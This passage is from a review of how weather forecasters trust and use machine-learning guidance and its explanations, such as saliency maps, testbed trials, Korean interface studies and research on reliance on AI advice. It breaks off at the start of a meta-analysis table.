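These forecasters wanted to use guidance repeatedly themselves, and training alone would not be enough. Forecaster 2 did not necessarily believe a favourable study until they had tried the model a couple of times. Forecaster 14 said it would take multiple cases, not just one or two, to make new guidance more trustworthy. This is partly because a model may do well where its developers tested it and badly in the forecaster's own area. With use, forecasters build up what Forecaster 1 called a "catalog or library in their mind" of which model does better in which situation, and they learn to correct for each model's usual errors.

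Such a library could help a forecaster recognise when to follow guidance and when to reject it. But forecasters are slow to discover rare failures through personal experience. If a failure mode appears in 1 in 20 severe events, a forecaster who has used the guidance in 20 independent severe events has a 36% chance of never having seen it ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). Developers who have verified the guidance over hundreds of days can find such a failure and describe it to everyone.

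### Trust rose before anyone had used the guidance

Forecasters rated the guidance for trustworthiness from 0 to 10 after seeing a single introductory slide. Ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three of the forecasters who reviewed the hail product declined to give one because they knew too little about it. The forecasters then read about six topics and sorted each by whether it raised their trust, lowered it or made no difference. Four topics were the same for both products, and the other two differed.

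| Topic | Raised trust | No effect | Lowered trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning technique | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Training of the model | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Verification | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Developers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Interactive display (storm type) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Use with a second weather model (storm type) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Input variables (hail) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Comparison with official outlook (hail) | 4 | 3 | 0 |

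Of these 94 judgements, 71 were increases and only three were decreases. The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, with most at 7 or above. The forecasters gave all these ratings before any of them had used the guidance to make a forecast.

Some of the increase in trust was reasonable, since good verification statistics are a good reason to trust a model more. But 11 of the 16 forecasters also trusted the guidance more after reading about its developers, even though knowing the developers was not among the 13 attributes in the survey. Information that forecasters do not consider essential can evidently still increase their trust. The same might be true of saliency maps, which were not among the six topics.

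The same fact could also make some forecasters more cautious and others more trusting. The developers had trained the storm-type network on simulations from one weather model and then applied it to another. Two forecasters considered this a reason for caution. Four trusted the guidance more after seeing the comparison, partly because the predicted storms made sense given what they knew of the second model.

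The study had no comparison group that read uninformative material, and nobody reviewed deliberately poor guidance, so it can't show whether the forecasters would have noticed untrustworthy guidance. They remained cautious about using the guidance they saw. Forecaster 2 finished at 8 but would not trust the product completely without personal experience, because machine learning "can get spurious results". Forecaster 16, who settled on about 6, wanted to see more events and compare the predictions with actual radar.

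### Do forecasters want to look inside the model?

Forecasters disagree about how much they need to know. *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters’ Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) combines the same 16 interviews with 13 more about coastal fog, which ran from December 2022 to July 2023. Its evidence therefore partly overlaps, but its analysis covers different questions, about machine learning in general.

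Several forecasters cared little about how a product was developed as long as it verified well and helped with their hardest forecasting problems. Researchers waited until the end of the interview to tell 12 of the 29 forecasters that the product they had been reviewing used machine learning. None of the 12 said that this lowered their opinion of it, and one forecaster admitted that they would probably assume a machine-learning product was better.

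Others wanted more than verification. One coastal forecaster (CF10) said that forecasters do not trust a black box even when they see its verification, and need "a bit of a peek under the hood". CF10 wanted to see the ingredients and what the AI was "picking up on", which comes close to asking for a saliency map. CF10 wanted this because it would increase trust, and did not say it would help anyone spot a bad forecast.

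Another coastal forecaster, CF09, feared that people would come to trust a machine-learning tool and then use it in circumstances outside its training data, where it could fail badly. CF09 would rather rely on a physics-based model for extremes than on a machine-learning model whose test cases included only one example from the county. Several forecasters shared the concern about rare events, and some also worried about overreliance.

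Some forecasters held mistaken beliefs about machine learning. Several expected the guidance to keep learning from its errors after each forecast, but developers usually train a model once and retrain it occasionally, if at all. One thought machine learning could offer solutions free of human bias, but people had labelled the training images for the storm-type product by hand, and experts often disagree about storm types. A heatmap would not correct either belief, but a short training module could.

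Wirz and colleagues note that forecasters who oppose machine learning may have declined to take part, or may have been reluctant to criticise it to the researchers. The interviews could therefore make forecasters look more open to machine-learning guidance than they are.

A larger survey gives reason to doubt that opacity is a special obstacle for machine learning. For *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology*, Harrison, McGovern and colleagues (2025) surveyed participants in the 2021 Spring Forecasting Experiment at NOAA's Hazardous Weather Testbed, where forecasters and researchers try out experimental guidance. There were 133 forecasters, researchers and students over five weeks, according to McGovern's *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts*. They rated how important various factors were in deciding whether a product would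 be useful in their own forecasting, and said whether their answers changed for machine learning.

The participants judged machine-learning products much as they judged other guidance. This suggests that a machine-learning product has to meet the usual requirements, and that an explanation will not make up for poor verification. Transparency may still matter to forecasters, since they may want it equally from every kind of guidance.

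Operational forecasters, researchers and academics differed notably over which factors matter most to a new product's success in operations, so developers can't assume that forecasters want the same explanations developers find useful. Harrison and colleagues emphasise the need for thorough training and for products whose behaviour people can explain. Explaining a product's behaviour is a broader aim than explaining a single output, and a plain description of when the product tends to overpredict would also serve it.

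McGovern also presents a later survey by Madsen and colleagues. Its participants had compared three global AI models with the physics-based Global Forecast System at the 2024 testbed. Both forecasters and researchers rated knowing the developers as the least important factor for trust. Recommendations from others mattered less to forecasters than to researchers and model developers, which fits the interviews, where forecasters insisted on trying guidance for themselves. The remaining factors were about equally important to both groups.

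### What "explainable" means to a forecaster

Developers and forecasters may also mean different things by "explainable". In the technical literature, a model is explainable to the extent that people can understand it with methods applied after training, such as attributions. Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024), in *Forecaster Perceptions of Trustworthiness, Explainability, and Interpretability*, asked more than 25 National Weather Service forecasters what "trustworthy", "explainable" and "interpretable" meant to them. In the preliminary results, the forecasters focused on their own experience with a product, its interface, and whether it would play a role in their communication with colleagues and with partners such as emergency managers and broadcast meteorologists.

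Communication is a large part of a forecaster's job. Many of the forecasters Wirz and colleagues interviewed hoped that better guidance would give them more time and confidence to communicate, and some expected communication to take up more of their work in future. For them, a good explanation may be one they can repeat over the phone to someone deciding whether to close a school. "The storm is rotating and moving into more unstable air" is much easier to repeat than a heatmap is to describe.

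### Which of these requests could a saliency map meet?

The interviews and surveys contain five different requests, and a saliency map is better suited to some of them than to others.

| What forecasters want | What a saliency map could contribute |
|---|---|
| Physical plausibility | The areas that influenced the model, for comparison with a conceptual model |
| Failure modes | A hint at most, if the map looks odd |
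| Inputs | Which inputs mattered, but not their values |
| Track record | Nothing |
| Reasons to pass on | A starting point that the forecaster would have to translate and check |

Saliency explanations are best suited to questions about inputs. Forecaster 5's unexpected supercell raised one such question, and Forecaster 2 wanted to know whether a model was especially sensitive to dew point, a measure of moisture. Some of those who reviewed the hail product gained nothing from the list of input variables because they still didn't know how sensitive the model was to each one. An attribution method can provide that information, but not if the results are merged into a single heatmap. The network that Flora and colleagues trained has 63 input maps, and a separate heatmap for each would be unmanageable. A short ranking of the variables, with a heatmap for the top one or two, would be more practical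 on shift.

Physical plausibility is harder to assess. Forecasters already check whether the output makes sense, and a saliency map would let them check the model's apparent reasons too. Hill argues in *AI and Applications to Hazardous Weather Forecasting* that explanations build forecasters' trust, especially when a model uses the same ingredients forecasters would. His random forests learned without specific instruction that instability and wind shear are important for hail. This is reassuring about the models in general, but a model that uses the right ingredients can still produce a bad forecast, for instance because the simulated instability is wrong that day.

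Saliency maps have a more basic limitation in revealing failure modes, because each map describes one forecast and a failure mode is a pattern across many. Attribution methods also return scores for any input, however unfamiliar to the model. If an extreme storm were unlike those in the training data, as CF09 feared, the map might still highlight the storm's core just as it would for a familiar storm. Verification results sorted by type of weather would give a more direct warning, although forecasters might not act on it.

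A saliency map shows why the model gave a 60% probability, but not why the storm is dangerous. Before giving emergency managers the model's reason, a forecaster would need to confirm from observations that it was also true of the real storm.

### Why preferences are not enough

Asking forecasters what they want is a sensible way to begin designing an explanation, but people can like things that don't help them decide well. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) used forecasters' feedback to design a Korean interface in *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*. At the 2024 testbed, participants judged the Global Forecast System, a physics-based model, to be the best model on 11 of 20 days and Google's GraphCast on four. They favored the physics-based model more often than objective scores supported, probably because its maps contained more realistic detail, according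 to the summary McGovern presents.

The same could happen with explanations. Forecasters might like a detailed saliency map that doesn't improve their accuracy, or make fewer errors with a plain list of failure modes that they find dull. None of these interviews and surveys measured whether forecasters followed guidance when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong.

Cains and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters may not act as they intend, and suggest comparing the study's results with what forecasters do in real training sessions or on shift. They also propose studying how forecasters respond when an explanation conflicts with their own conceptual model. A forecaster might then rightly reject an AI model that relied on something irrelevant, or wrongly reject one that had detected a real signal the forecaster hadn't considered.

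## What happened when forecasters were given guidance with explanations?

In the main trial of explained guidance, forecasters who had machine-learning guidance and explanations made better forecasts than forecasters who had neither. Nobody in the trial had the guidance without the explanations, so the improvement may have come entirely from the guidance. A smaller Korean study compared the same guidance with and without explanations, but the researchers asked four forecasters for their opinions and did not score any forecasts.

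### How the Warn-on-Forecast trial worked

In *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance*, Flora, Gallo and colleagues (2024) describe a trial they ran at NOAA's Hazardous Weather Testbed on weekdays from 2 May to 3 June 2022. The testbed had 260 participants that spring, including National Weather Service forecasters from 25 local offices. All attended online, most for a single week.

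The organisers randomly assigned participants to two groups, one with the machine-learning guidance and one without. Each group had two National Weather Service forecasters and four to six other people, such as researchers and model developers. Participants spent part of the week in each group, so someone might work without the guidance from Monday to Wednesday and with it on Thursday and Friday.

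The control group had the full set of Warn-on-Forecast products, which come from 18 simulations of the same storms. The other group also had the machine-learning guidance and its explanations. To produce the guidance, a computer combined the simulated positions of each storm over 30 minutes into a storm track. Machine-learning models then estimated the probability that the storm would produce a tornado, hail at least 2.54 cm across, or wind of at least 50 knots (93 km/h). The models were logistic regressions, which add up weighted predictors, and random forests.

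Both groups forecast the same live weather. Each afternoon, they drew maps of the probability of each hazard for two one-hour periods, starting at 2100 and 2200 UTC (4 and 5 p.m. in Oklahoma). They drew first versions between 1915 and 2015 UTC and revised them over the following hour as new simulations arrived. People using the guidance had to convert its probability for each storm into a probability for each place on the map.

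The forecasters worked with live weather, so they could not remember how a case had turned out. The organisers moved the forecast area each day to follow the storms, covering at least three regions a week, so no forecaster worked only in regions they already knew.

Flora and colleagues scored the outlooks against official storm reports, counting an event at every point within 39 km of a report. They scored the National Weather Service forecasters separately from the other participants, whose outlooks they averaged into one.

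### What did the explanation show?

The explanation was a graphic that appeared when a participant clicked on a storm track. It showed five predictors for the chosen hazard and marked where the storm's value for each fell among the values for past storms that had produced that hazard. The predictors were the same for every storm. Flora and colleagues chose them in advance by combining several ranking methods with their own knowledge of severe weather.

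This graphic is not a saliency map. It has no heatmap and doesn't score how much each predictor contributed to the displayed probability. Both kinds of model used the same five predictors, so the graphic would have looked identical even if the random forest gave a storm 60% and the logistic regression gave it 30%. A participant could not have used it to find out why the two models differed.

The graphic comes closer to showing the input values behind an output, which at least half of the interviewed forecasters called essential. It also gave them a reference for judging whether a value was high or low.

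However, the graphic compared each storm only with past storms that had produced the hazard, and values typical of those storms may also be common in harmless ones. Suppose one storm in 20 produces large hail, and wind shear as strong as today's occurs in 80% of hail-producing storms and 40% of the rest. Out of 1,000 storms, 40 would have strong shear and hail, while 380 would have strong shear without hail. Today's storm would look typical of past hail producers on the graphic, but based on shear alone, its chance of producing hail would be 40 in 420, or about 10%. A second curve for storms that didn't produce the hazard would have shown this.

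### Better outlooks, but no clear gain in confidence

The forecasters with guidance did better than the control forecasters on all three hazards. The area under their curve on the performance diagram was 20–25% higher for wind and hail, and more than 50% higher for tornadoes. These are relative gains, so a rise from 0.40 to 0.50 would count as 25%.

The tornado result deserves much less weight than the other two. The forecast periods contained only 70 tornado reports, compared with 815 for wind. Every group also scored much lower on tornadoes, so a small improvement there is a large percentage increase.

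The forecasters with guidance also issued the most reliable probabilities and had the highest Brier skill scores for all three hazards. The non-forecasters had used the guidance for two or three days at most, but with it their averaged outlook scored about as well as or better than the professional forecasters without it. Flora and colleagues attribute the better outlooks to the explicit hazard probabilities, which the control group lacked. Averaging may also have helped the non-forecasters by evening out individual mistakes.

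Two days show how the guidance could change an outlook. On 3 May, the raw simulations contained only a weak wind signal over northwest Ohio, but the machine-learning guidance highlighted the area. The forecasters who saw it included northwest Ohio in their outlook, which verified well there, while the control forecasters badly underestimated the event. On 26 May, the control forecasters drew a wind area six times as large as the one from the forecasters with guidance. One of the forecasters with guidance had drawn a small area that matched the reports well.

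When the forecasters with guidance did badly, so did those without it. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests the guidance rarely led people into errors that others avoided. But it also means the trial had few cases in which the guidance was wrong and a forecaster working without it would have been right, and those cases would best reveal overreliance.

The next day, participants rated the outlooks from 1 to 5, using storm reports, official warnings and radar estimates of hail size. For all three hazards, they rated the forecasters' outlooks significantly higher when the forecasters had used the guidance. Some participants rated outlooks they had helped draw, but most of the ratings came from other people.

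The two groups had been about equally confident before anyone knew how the weather would turn out. Slightly more participants with guidance called themselves very or extremely confident about hail and tornadoes, but the overall difference was not significant. Yet most participants with guidance said it had affected their confidence positively. They had to guess how confident they would have been without it, so the comparison between groups is better evidence. The guidance raised confidence when it agreed with what participants expected and lowered confidence when it didn't, and these effects may have partly cancelled out.

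Participants with guidance reported viewing significantly more Warn-on-Forecast products than the control group did. They often viewed 11 or more, while the control group commonly viewed ten or fewer. Flora and colleagues had expected the guidance to save work, since it condenses many simulated fields into one probability. They think the participants were checking the new guidance against other products before relying on it, especially when it highlighted somewhere unexpected, such as northwest Ohio.

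### How participants used the explanations

Most participants rated the explanation graphics at least somewhat useful for every hazard, though slightly less useful than the guidance itself. Their written comments were more mixed. Flora and colleagues asked how the graphics had affected confidence, and 104 of the 122 responses came from people who reported using them. Many felt that the graphics had made no difference.

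Many participants also said they had barely used the graphics, or hadn't used them at all. They found the graphics unfamiliar and were unsure how to adjust the outlook based on them. The graphics offer little help with that step, because a participant who learns that a storm's wind shear is typical of past storms that produced hail still has to decide whether to draw a 15% or 30% contour.

Forecasters who said the graphics had increased their confidence often explained that they now understood the model's inputs better. Others found that the graphics added to what was already too much information, even though they had about an hour to draw each version of their outlooks.

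The researchers also showed participants a picture of two possible designs, one with the same predictors for every storm and one with predictors chosen for the particular storm. The storm-specific design was the most popular choice, followed by no preference. One participant wanted the fixed predictors in regions where strong winds are common and the storm-specific ones where such winds are rare. Another suggested showing two or three of each.

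Storm-specific predictors would be closer to a local attribution, so some participants may have wanted the kind of information a saliency map provides. But they were judging a static picture, and some asked to see the designs in use during a real event before choosing.

### Why the trial cannot isolate the effect of explanations

The two groups differed in both guidance and explanations, so the trial could not separate their effects. Suppose the guidance alone would have improved the wind outlooks by 15 percentage points on some score, and the explanations added another 7. The trial would have shown a gain of 22 points. It would have shown the same gain if the guidance alone raised the score by 30 points and the explanations lowered it by 8 by distracting people. Separating the effects would have required a third group with the guidance but not the explanations.

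Participants made little use of the graphics, so a large benefit from them is unlikely, and Flora and colleagues are probably right to credit the hazard probabilities. But they did not record which products each participant opened, so they could not check whether participants drew better outlooks after looking at a graphic.

They also acknowledge that the participants with guidance may have done better partly because they looked at more products. An earlier, more detailed study of forecasters using the Warn-on-Forecast System found no significant relationship between the number of products viewed and forecast quality, so the extra products are less likely to explain much of the gain.

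The organisers trusted the control group not to look at the machine-learning guidance, and reminded them often. Both groups used the same website, and there was no time to build a way of blocking access. If some people in the control group looked anyway, the groups would have become more alike, and the trial would have underestimated the combined benefit of the guidance and explanations. Peeking therefore can't explain why the group with guidance did better.

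The choice of participants is a more serious limitation. National Weather Service forecasters applied to take part, and regional managers selected them. Flora and colleagues expect such volunteers to be keen on new guidance, and suggest that some may have trusted it too much. More sceptical forecasters might have gained less from the probabilities. They might also have used the explanations more, to check guidance they doubted.

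Finally, participants with the guidance did not first record a forecast without it, so nobody can tell when it changed their minds. The main comparisons are also between the two groups of participants, not between participants and the guidance alone. The trial therefore shows that forecasters with the whole package produced better outlooks, but not how often they followed wrong guidance or whether their outlooks were better than the guidance alone.

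### What did the Korean forecasters ask for?

Kim and colleagues designed their interface around a list of questions people commonly ask about AI systems. Between April 2022 and April 2023, they held 16 online meetings with Korea's National Institute of Meteorological Sciences and three in-person consultations with outside experts.

The institute had built a neural network that predicts no rain, light rain or heavy rain one to six hours ahead. It uses seven radar images from the past hour, the location and the date. For heavy rain (at least 10 mm an hour), its critical success index falls from 0.43 one hour ahead to 0.07 six hours ahead, so forecasters had good reason to ask when to trust it.

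The discussions produced three requirements:

- **Performance:** how well the model does in different kinds of rain, so that forecasters know its systematic biases.
- **Reasoning:** why the model predicts that rain will grow, move or die out, and especially which early signs point to places that need close monitoring.
- **Confidence:** how reliable the prediction is at each location.

To show forecasters how well the model performs, the team trained a second network to sort each situation into one of five rainfall types, such as a monsoon front or an isolated thunderstorm, or into a no-rain class. The interface shows how well the forecasting model has done in that type of situation. This comes close to the description of failure modes that American forecasters wanted, but the evidence behind it is limited. In one-hour forecasts, the model performed best in inland cyclones, a type for which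 the team had only 24 labelled samples. Kim and colleagues say that an operational version would need more data.

A correction for the model's overconfidence reduced the average gap between its confidence and its actual accuracy. For forecasts six hours ahead, the gap fell from 32 percentage points to 0.3, but four hours ahead it fell only from 23 to 17. The correction mainly changed how certain the rain forecast appeared and left the forecast itself almost unchanged.

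### Choosing and reading the saliency maps

To explain the model's reasoning, Kim and colleagues used attributions, and they chose the attribution method with a deletion test. For each method, they removed the highest-scored parts of the input in order of importance and measured how quickly the model's performance fell. Performance should fall quickly if the method has correctly identified what the model relies on. Integrated gradients caused the steepest fall, so they chose it.

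The test is a reasonable way to compare how faithful several methods are to the same model. However, a radar image with pieces missing may look unlike anything the model saw in training, which may account for some of the damage to its predictions. The test also doesn't measure whether a forecaster will understand the saliency map.

Outside experts then examined maps for extreme rainfall during the summer of 2020. In one case, a monsoon front was bringing storms from west to east, and the map was brightest along the edge of the radar coverage, probably because the storms were entering from beyond it. Kim and colleagues call the bright edge an artefact. The map may still have been faithful, since the edge was the nearest place where the model's input could have contained any sign of the approaching rain. A forecaster who recognised the pattern would learn that the model lacked important information,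 but one who didn't might search the edge for a storm feature that wasn't there.

The other two cases fitted the experts' conceptual models better. In one, a cyclone, the map seemed to highlight broken rain cells that were moving against the advance of the cold front and dying away. In the other, it highlighted the area along the Taebaek mountains where moist air from the seas on both sides of Korea was rising and converging.

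However, the model had no wind, humidity or terrain data, so the experts supplied the physical explanation themselves. The map showed only that the model had responded to radar echoes in the right place. The researchers had also selected the cases for their recognisable weather patterns, which makes agreement more likely than on an ordinary shift.

The most practical finding came from averaging attributions over 75 samples, which showed that each prediction depended mainly on radar data within about 150 km, especially from the west, where Korea's weather usually comes from. Rain moving at 60 km an hour covers that distance in two and a half hours. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model's predictions three hours or more ahead may be guesses. Developers could tell forecasters this in one sentence during training, without asking them to read a saliency map.

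### Four forecasters and three prototypes

Four forecasters from the Korea Meteorological Administration then tried three versions of the interface. Prototype A showed only the predictions, and Prototype B added panels on performance, reasoning and confidence. Prototype C simplified the reasoning panel and added weather maps that the model had not used, so forecasters could check the prediction against other evidence. The forecasters answered questions on a five-point scale about whether each explanation was easy to understand, whether they would use it in practice and whether they could trust the prediction.

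The forecasters trusted the predictions more with prototypes B and C than with A. The performance and confidence panels both increased trust somewhat. But the forecasters found the reasoning panel, which contained the attributions, hard to understand, and they thought they were unlikely to use either it or the confidence panel in practice. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the effort the panels required, since forecasters often have to decide quickly. The Korean agency produces an average of 2.2 terabytes of forecasting data a day, so forecasters already have a lot of other information to consider.

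With four people, these ratings can only be suggestive. If explanations made no difference and each forecaster was equally likely to prefer either of two prototypes, all four would still agree one time in eight by chance. The result for prototype C is also hard to interpret, because the extra weather maps may have raised trust by themselves. A forecaster who can check a prediction against other observations has a better reason to trust it than one who has seen only a heatmap.

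According to the abstract, explanations increased "decision utility" as well as trust. Here "decision utility" means how useful the forecasters thought the explanations would be, since they issued no forecasts for the researchers to score. Unlike the American trial, the study compared the same predictions with and without explanations. But Kim and colleagues did not test whether trust rose less for wrong predictions than for right ones.

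They give a partly technical explanation for the heatmaps' unpopularity. Radar shows where rain is falling, the end result of many physical processes, so a map drawn over radar images can show little more than the horizontal movement of rain cells. Forecasters had asked for early signs of growth, but some of those signs, such as unstable air, were never among the model's inputs, so a faithful saliency map could not highlight them.

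### Newer explanations that still need a trial

Some members of the Korean team responded by replacing heatmaps with past cases. *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for a related rainfall model. The forecaster selects an area of rain, and the tool finds the three past cases that produced the most similar activity inside the network. For each case, it lists the five most probable rainfall mechanisms, using labels taken largely from forecasters' reports. For a long band of heavy summer rain, for example, the tool retrieved other bands associated with stationary fronts and the edge of the North Pacific High.

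This format suits forecasters better because they already reason with named mechanisms and remembered cases, and they can look up what the weather did next in a past case. Interviews with users also determined how many cases and mechanisms to show. The search takes 1.5 seconds and finds similar cases almost as accurately as a version that compares everything in the relevant layer of the network, which takes 6.8 seconds.

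The labels are right only about 77% of the time, though, and the tool gives some wrong labels a very high probability. When snow melts as it falls, it can reflect radar so strongly that it resembles heavy rain, an effect known as a bright band. The tool tended to label such cases as convection, the rising of warm air that drives thunderstorms, with a probability close to 100%. Kim and colleagues suggest that engineers could use this pattern to detect measurement errors. A forecaster who did not know about the pattern would see a familiar mechanism, labeled with near certainty, that supported a forecast of too much rain.

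The team says the interface is ready to deploy on the Korean agency's internal network. They tested the search and the labels and worked through example cases, but did not compare forecasts made with and without it.

Developers have also built saliency tools for the newer global models. *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) presents software that draws attributions for Microsoft's Aurora model on an interactive map and lets users overlay fields such as wind or humidity. In the paper's example, an imaginary scientist investigates a humidity forecast for Zurich. When the forecast looks further ahead, the influential areas are farther away, over western France and northern Spain, which were upwind of Zurich.

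Koprolin and colleagues say that this makes the pattern plausible, but they warn that visual agreement is not enough to establish a physical mechanism. They checked that the attributions approximately added up as they should and that scrambling the model's weights removed the learned patterns. They leave evaluation with weather or climate scientists to future work.

### Warning tools that list their inputs

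Forecasters on warning duty already use a simpler form of explanation in ProbSevere. This set of machine-learning models estimates the probability of hail, damaging wind and tornadoes for every storm it identifies in the contiguous United States. When a forecaster moves the mouse over a storm, the display shows the probabilities and the predictor values. The third version became operational in August 2025, according to *ProbSevere v3*, a page from CIMSS, a satellite research institute at the University of Wisconsin.

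CIMSS's *ProbSevere Quick Guide* (2025) also lists failure modes. ProbSevere often gives low probabilities to shallow storms and those with little lightning, and poor tracking in squall lines can distort the trend. The guide's testbed survey asked forecasters whether ProbSevere had increased their lead time and confidence. Their answers are opinions about the whole tool, so they can't show whether the predictor values improved anyone's decisions.

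Extra variables can also distract forecasters. LightningCast uses satellite images to estimate the probability of lightning within the next hour. According to CIMSS's *LightningCast v1 vs v2* (2026), the first version is moving into operations while forecasters evaluate the second at the testbed. A forecaster who compared the two wrote in *Tuesdays HWT*, an NSSL testbed blog post, that the number of variables on the dashboard was a little confusing. Over time, the forecaster mostly watched the trend instead. One person's comment is weak evidence, but it matches the complaints of information overload in the Warn-on-Forecast trial.

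Testbeds mainly collect this sort of feedback because they exist to improve products before release. The 2025 testbed report from GOES-R, the US weather satellite programme, describes surveys, debriefs, blog posts and informal conversations, which typically produced suggestions about performance, displays and training. AI2ES (2023), a US research institute for trustworthy AI in weather and coastal science, also relied on interviews rather than a trial for coastal fog guidance.

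The most detailed of these evaluations tested TORP, a random forest that estimates the probability of a tornado for each area of rotation on radar. In *The 2021 Hazardous Weather Testbed Experimental Warning Program Radar Convective Applications Experiment*, Sandmæl, Smith and colleagues (2023) asked 18 forecasters to try it over three weeks on live storms and archived cases. Sixteen came from the National Weather Service and two from the US Air Force.

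TORP's display gives more context than a list of inputs. Forecasters see an icon coloured by probability and can hover over it to read the predictors. Some values are labelled from "low" to "extreme", based on past severe storms, and an indicator shows whether a value is changing. Forecasters can hide anything they don't need. In the first week, one participant was unsure about using TORP, partly because the readout was poorly organised.

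All 18 forecasters preferred TORP to the tornado algorithm then in operation, which many of them rarely or never used because of its false alarms. Of the 18, 94% said it increased their confidence in warning situations, and in 71% of answers collected after individual cases, forecasters said it had increased warning lead time. Sandmæl and colleagues state that they did not design a controlled experiment, and the Warn-on-Forecast trial is a reason to be cautious about such answers. Most participants in that trial also reported a positive effect on confidence, yet the group with guidance was not significantly more confident than the control group.

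One forecaster's experience shows how TORP could improve a decision. While working on an archived squall line, the forecaster missed a weak tornado, then noticed that TORP's probability for it had been high compared with other areas of rotation. When a new area reached a similar probability (40–45%), the forecaster issued a warning 10 to 12 minutes before a tornado formed. The forecaster had learned from one outcome what a TORP probability meant in that kind of storm, and the account does not mention the list of predictors.

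Learning from a single tornado is risky because a forecaster who starts warning at 40% will also warn for some storms that produce no tornado. Without a control group, nobody knows how many of these false alarms TORP prompted.

Echoes from the ground also caused many false detections in TORP, usually with probabilities below 20%, and a new slider let forecasters hide them. Errors in the radar's wind measurements, including contamination from large hail, were more troublesome because they could produce higher probabilities. Experienced forecasters can often recognise hail contamination, but people with less radar training may not.

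Many forecasters told Sandmæl and colleagues that they became more accepting of false alarms once they understood how and why TORP reacted to bad data. They may have learned to discount those detections while continuing to use the rest, or the errors may have bothered them less. To find out, the researchers would have had to compare how often forecasters issued warnings on false detections before and after they learned the cause.

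## Do explanations make people in other fields follow wrong advice as well as right advice?

Often they do. In several experiments outside meteorology, people who saw explanations followed AI advice more often even when it was wrong, and their accuracy hardly changed. But explanations have reduced overreliance where they made advice easy to check, and following more advice is an improvement for people who had been ignoring good advice. Most participants were online workers doing short tasks, so the results apply to forecasters only indirectly. Unlike the Warn-on-Forecast trial, though, the experiments tested the same advice with and without an explanation.

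### An AI about as good as the people using it

The worry that explanations make people follow wrong advice as well as right advice comes mainly from one large experiment. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,626 online workers. Some judged whether beer reviews were mostly positive or negative, others did the same for book reviews, and the rest answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

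The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In pilot studies, people working alone classified 87% of beer reviews and 85% of book reviews correctly, so the researchers picked 50 of each on which the AI scored 84%. On the 20 LSAT questions, the AI scored 65% and people 67%. Participants judging reviews also earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't reach by copying the AI.

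Each group had about 100 people. One group had no help, and another saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the basic version highlighted the words that had most influenced the recommendation, much as a saliency map highlights parts of a radar image. A second version also highlighted words that favoured the opposite answer, and a third added those highlights only when the AI's confidence was low. The researchers also picked some highlights by hand, in case the automatic ones were too poor to help. They wrote all the LSAT explanations themselves, working from a test-preparation book.

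People shown the AI's recommendation and confidence classified 89% of beer reviews correctly, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. People and the AI together did better than either alone on all three tasks, a result called complementary performance. Adding basic highlights to the beer reviews gave 88%, not significantly different from 89%. Adding explanations to the confidence score did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, and hand-picked highlights did no better than automatic ones.

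On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer agreed with it more often, whether it was right or wrong. This made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in their overall scores.

On book reviews, by contrast, when the AI was wrong, people who saw the basic explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on this task and so learned to discount its advice. Participants judging book reviews were also the most likely to report ignoring the AI.

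The AI was wrong about only eight reviews in each set and seven LSAT questions, and everyone doing a task saw the same ones. The exception for book reviews and the harm on beer reviews may therefore each depend on quirks of eight reviews. The finding that explanations did not improve overall accuracy is more secure because it draws on all the examples.

The explanations also had little to add because the confidence score already showed people where to be careful. In each set of reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews with the lowest confidence scores. Forecasters are in a similar position, since weather guidance often comes as a probability. A heatmap next to a 60% chance of hail is useful only if it adds information beyond that probability.

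The third version, which highlighted opposing words only when the AI's confidence was low, made people agree less with the AI's uncertain recommendations, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. People who doubted a recommendation still had to find the right answer themselves, and they also had to catch the occasional mistake the AI made with high confidence.

### Why earlier studies could not reveal the problem

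Several earlier studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people it advised. The table compares three of these studies with the beer reviews.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Guessing income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
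| Judging nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Classifying beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 88% |

In the first three rows, people would have scored higher by copying the AI every time, so an explanation that merely persuaded them to copy it more often would have appeared to help.

Suppose that people and the AI make independent errors. In 100 hotel reviews, the AI would be right and the person wrong about 43 times, and the reverse would happen about seven times, so a person who always followed the AI would gain about 36 correct answers. For the beer reviews, the numbers are 15 and 13, so always following the AI would gain only about two. People can score 88% or 89% on the beer reviews only if they can tell, at least sometimes, which recommendations to reject.

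Alufaisan and Marusich (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, had already found signs of the same problem. They compared decisions people made without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus an explanation. The predictions tended to improve accuracy, but there was no conclusive evidence that explanations improved it further. People could detect wrong predictions to some extent, and explanations did not significantly change this ability.

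### What the pooled results show

Researchers have since combined many such experiments in meta-analyses. These usually report the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled nine articles. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026; XAI stands for explainable AI) used 27 articles.

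| Comparison | Meta-analysis | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
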